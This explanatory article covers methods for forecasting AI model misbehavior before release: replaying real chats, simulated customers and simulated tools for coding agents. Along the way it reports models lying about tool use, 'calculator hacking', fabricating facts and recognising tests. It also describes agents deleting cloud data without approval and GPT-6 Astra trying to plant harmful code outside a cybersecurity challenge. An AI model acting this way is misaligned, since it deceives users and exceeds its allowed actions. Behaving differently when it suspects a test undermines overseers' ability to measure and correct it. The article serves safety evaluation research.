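The prediction has to come before the outcome, because someone who knows the outcome can usually find a test that agrees with it. Suppose a company runs 20 worthless tests, each with a 10% chance of landing near the real rate by luck. There is an 88% chance that at least one will, and that test will look predictive if the company picks it afterward. A proper forecast specifies the behavior, users, dates and grader in advance, along with a simple rival method to beat. Williams and colleagues argue that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards".

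Developers can check forecasts against real deployment only for models they release. If the predicted behavior is so bad that the developer retrains the model before release, nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, call their method *Deployment Simulation*. It works as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
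2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each known behavior, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The study used GPT-5 only as a starting point and made forecasts for the other three releases. The researchers tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing search results.

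The same graders produced both the forecast and the outcome, so the study tests how well the method predicts what those graders will flag. A grader that misses half of all cases would make both figures too low, and they could still match.

### Which behaviors rose and which fell

The simplest forecast is whether a behavior will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing method uses difficult prompts, real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes over the three releases:

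| Size of the real change | Number | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Across all 20 behaviors, the simulation was right about 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which changes will be large, so the 74% figure is a better guide to how often the method will be right about a behavior chosen in advance.

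The difficult prompts missed six large changes, three of which concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change, which counted as a miss. On the other ten large changes, the difficult prompts were right seven times and the simulation nine times. Much of the simulation's advantage therefore arose because the extremism prompts had become too easy to distinguish between the models.

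### A forecast of no change

Predicting the rate itself is harder. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company reports that forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger. These are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
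|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Mentioning an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any method that reflects this will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates was about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error was also about the same for both methods, a factor of 1.5.

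The researchers had expected the simulation to beat this forecast of no change, and registered that hypothesis publicly in advance. If a grader flags K of N replies, a forecast p gets this score, where lower is better:

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true rate. The simulation's forecasts scored better than GPT-5.2's rates on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average, so the study found no evidence for the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The simulation's largest loss was on fabricated facts, where its forecast was 2.5 times too low and GPT-5.2's rate was much closer. The simulation had smaller errors for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine that changed less. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, and can add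 error when little has changed.

The history of the GPT-5.4 forecasts also weakens the comparison with difficult prompts. The researchers filed their first forecasts on March 6, before the release, and these were not significantly better than either rival method. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, the day before they looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.006). The researchers then found mistakes in the figures for both rival methods, and correcting them raised this p-value to 0.047. Because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the result as confirmed.

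### Unfaithful simulation and changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by having it also write new replies in its own conversations:

forecast / real rate = (A / B) × (B / C)

A, the forecast, is GPT-5.4's rate when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations. B is its rate when it continues its own conversations, and C is its rate in real deployment. A/B shows the effect of changed conversations, and B/C shows the effect of unfaithful simulation. These effects can cancel out. If A/B is 0.5 and B/C is 2, then A equals C and the forecast is exactly right by accident.

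Unfaithful simulation caused most of the largest errors. The forecast was off by a factor of 21 for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the graders flagged about three cases of calculator hacking, while the real rate would have produced about 70, so chance can't explain the gap. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed.

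A developer can measure this kind of error before a release by simulating the current model and comparing the results with its real conversations. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior.

However, improving the simulation can make earlier forecasts impossible to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) included forecasts from a version of the method that the company called experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed the method so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates.

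Changes in how people use ChatGPT also matter. The rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve forecasts. However, OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

### Whether the replayed conversations look like tests

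Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own behavior and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched its reasoning for metagaming and for statements that it was in an alignment test:

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| Stated that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

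The model classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones. The other two simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Many traditional tests were recognizable from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

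If these judgments reflect what the model assumes while it replies, r and s in the formula for recognition error are nearly equal, and recognition should hardly affect the forecast. However, a model with equal rates might still be able to distinguish the two kinds of conversation if given both side by side. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations in this test, while a forecast requires a new model to continue an older model's conversations. The GPT-5.4 forecast is reassuring on this point, since the model mentioned an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies in the simulation and 2.2 times per 100,000 in real use.

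### One reply after a real history

Each forecast uses only one new reply per conversation. This can be enough to estimate the deployment rate per reply because the replies follow many randomly chosen histories, including both openings and late turns.

Those histories don't include the new model's own earlier replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but they give no figures. In the breakdown of errors, which is better evidence, replacing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's own changed the measured rates by at most a factor of 2.5, so it mattered fairly little for these behaviors which model had written the history. The two models are closely related, and the effect could be larger for a model that steers conversations in a new direction.

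Each of these samples is short, but there are many of them. At GPT-5.4's real rates, 300 replies would contain about four flags across all 20 behaviors combined, and about one for the most common behavior. A rate per reply also doesn't show whether failures cluster in a few conversations, or what an agent will do over hundreds of steps.

### Simulated customers

The alternative is to simulate the user as well, as *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) did for a customer-service agent at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. Language models generated the customers' messages in response to the agent over several turns, and invented results replaced those from the bank's own systems. The researchers compared four versions of the agent that Nubank had already released, using 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each.

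An automatic grader checked five kinds of failure, such as mishandling a request for a new card. The overall failure scores in simulation and in real use correlated at 0.74 across the four versions. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. With four versions, a random order would match the real ranking at least this closely one time in six. A simpler simulation, which prompted a language model to play the customer without detailed planning, ranked the best version last.

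The simulated customers sent at least six messages in 55% of conversations, compared with 24% for real customers. Staff who knew the product correctly identified 84% of real conversations and 70% of simulated ones from the text alone. Replaying real conversations avoids this problem, but then the customer can't respond to the new model.

Nubank also used the simulation to choose which changes to try on real customers. With a new agent developed this way, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher than with its predecessor. Replacing that agent's model with one chosen from 29 simulated set-ups raised the share by a further 8.8 points, with no significant change in customer satisfaction. The chosen agents worked well, but Nubank didn't try the rejected ones on customers, so these results can't establish whether the simulation picked better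 agents than chance would have. The comparison across four versions is more direct evidence that the simulation predicts real results, though it was made after those versions were already in use.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the result of each tool call. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to some network services.

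They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The researchers had adjusted the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so the 49.5% figure may not hold for other judges or models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time.

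OpenAI also used this method to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. It saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. This is a useful check, but OpenAI didn't publish the rates it saw in real use, and some of the replayed sessions came from employees using a nearly finished version of the same model.

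For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a 53% reduction. With counts this small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

Test recognition was a bigger problem here than in the chat study. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Recognition is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, but Astra may have recognized other tests without showing it in its reasoning.

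### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside testers can't replay a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of these chats. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

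In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared five OpenAI models on 19 behaviors. The rates measured using old public chats from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in real deployment. When they ranked the models separately for each behavior, which removes the effect of some behaviors being common in every model, the average rank correlation was 0.57. Old public chats can therefore reveal some real differences between new models.

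Sheahan and Carroll report that forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for six behaviors closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. But they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold for a group of eight behaviors that includes all six, so the two figures must use different measures. When the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, as would usually be the case for an outside tester, that average rose only to 4.0-fold, although errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

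They also used GPT-5.4 to check for any misbehavior in 15 models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. The models came from four companies, and eleven of them also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. The two methods' rankings of these eleven models correlated at 0.97, which is surprising because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages. Both methods may detect a broad tendency like the single factor that Petrova and Burden found. Or, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures, in which case the correlation is weak evidence about dangerous ones.

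### Behavior that replayed conversations miss

All the Deployment Simulation results come from OpenAI's researchers, and most concern one family of models in ordinary ChatGPT use. The chat study left out business accounts, other companies' products built on the models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Error rates could differ in any of these cases.

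OpenAI also doesn't expect its simulations to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Extrapolation methods might help measure rarer failures, but only if the old conversations contain the situations that cause them.

A model with new abilities may face situations that the old conversations don't contain, because people seldom ask a model to do something it can't. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures will appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. The search for new kinds of misbehavior has been tested little so far. It would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but calculator hacking was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

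Developers therefore still need tests aimed at particular dangers. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the setting was a simulation, so these rates may not apply to real work. But a replay of employees' ordinary coding sessions probably wouldn't include this situation.
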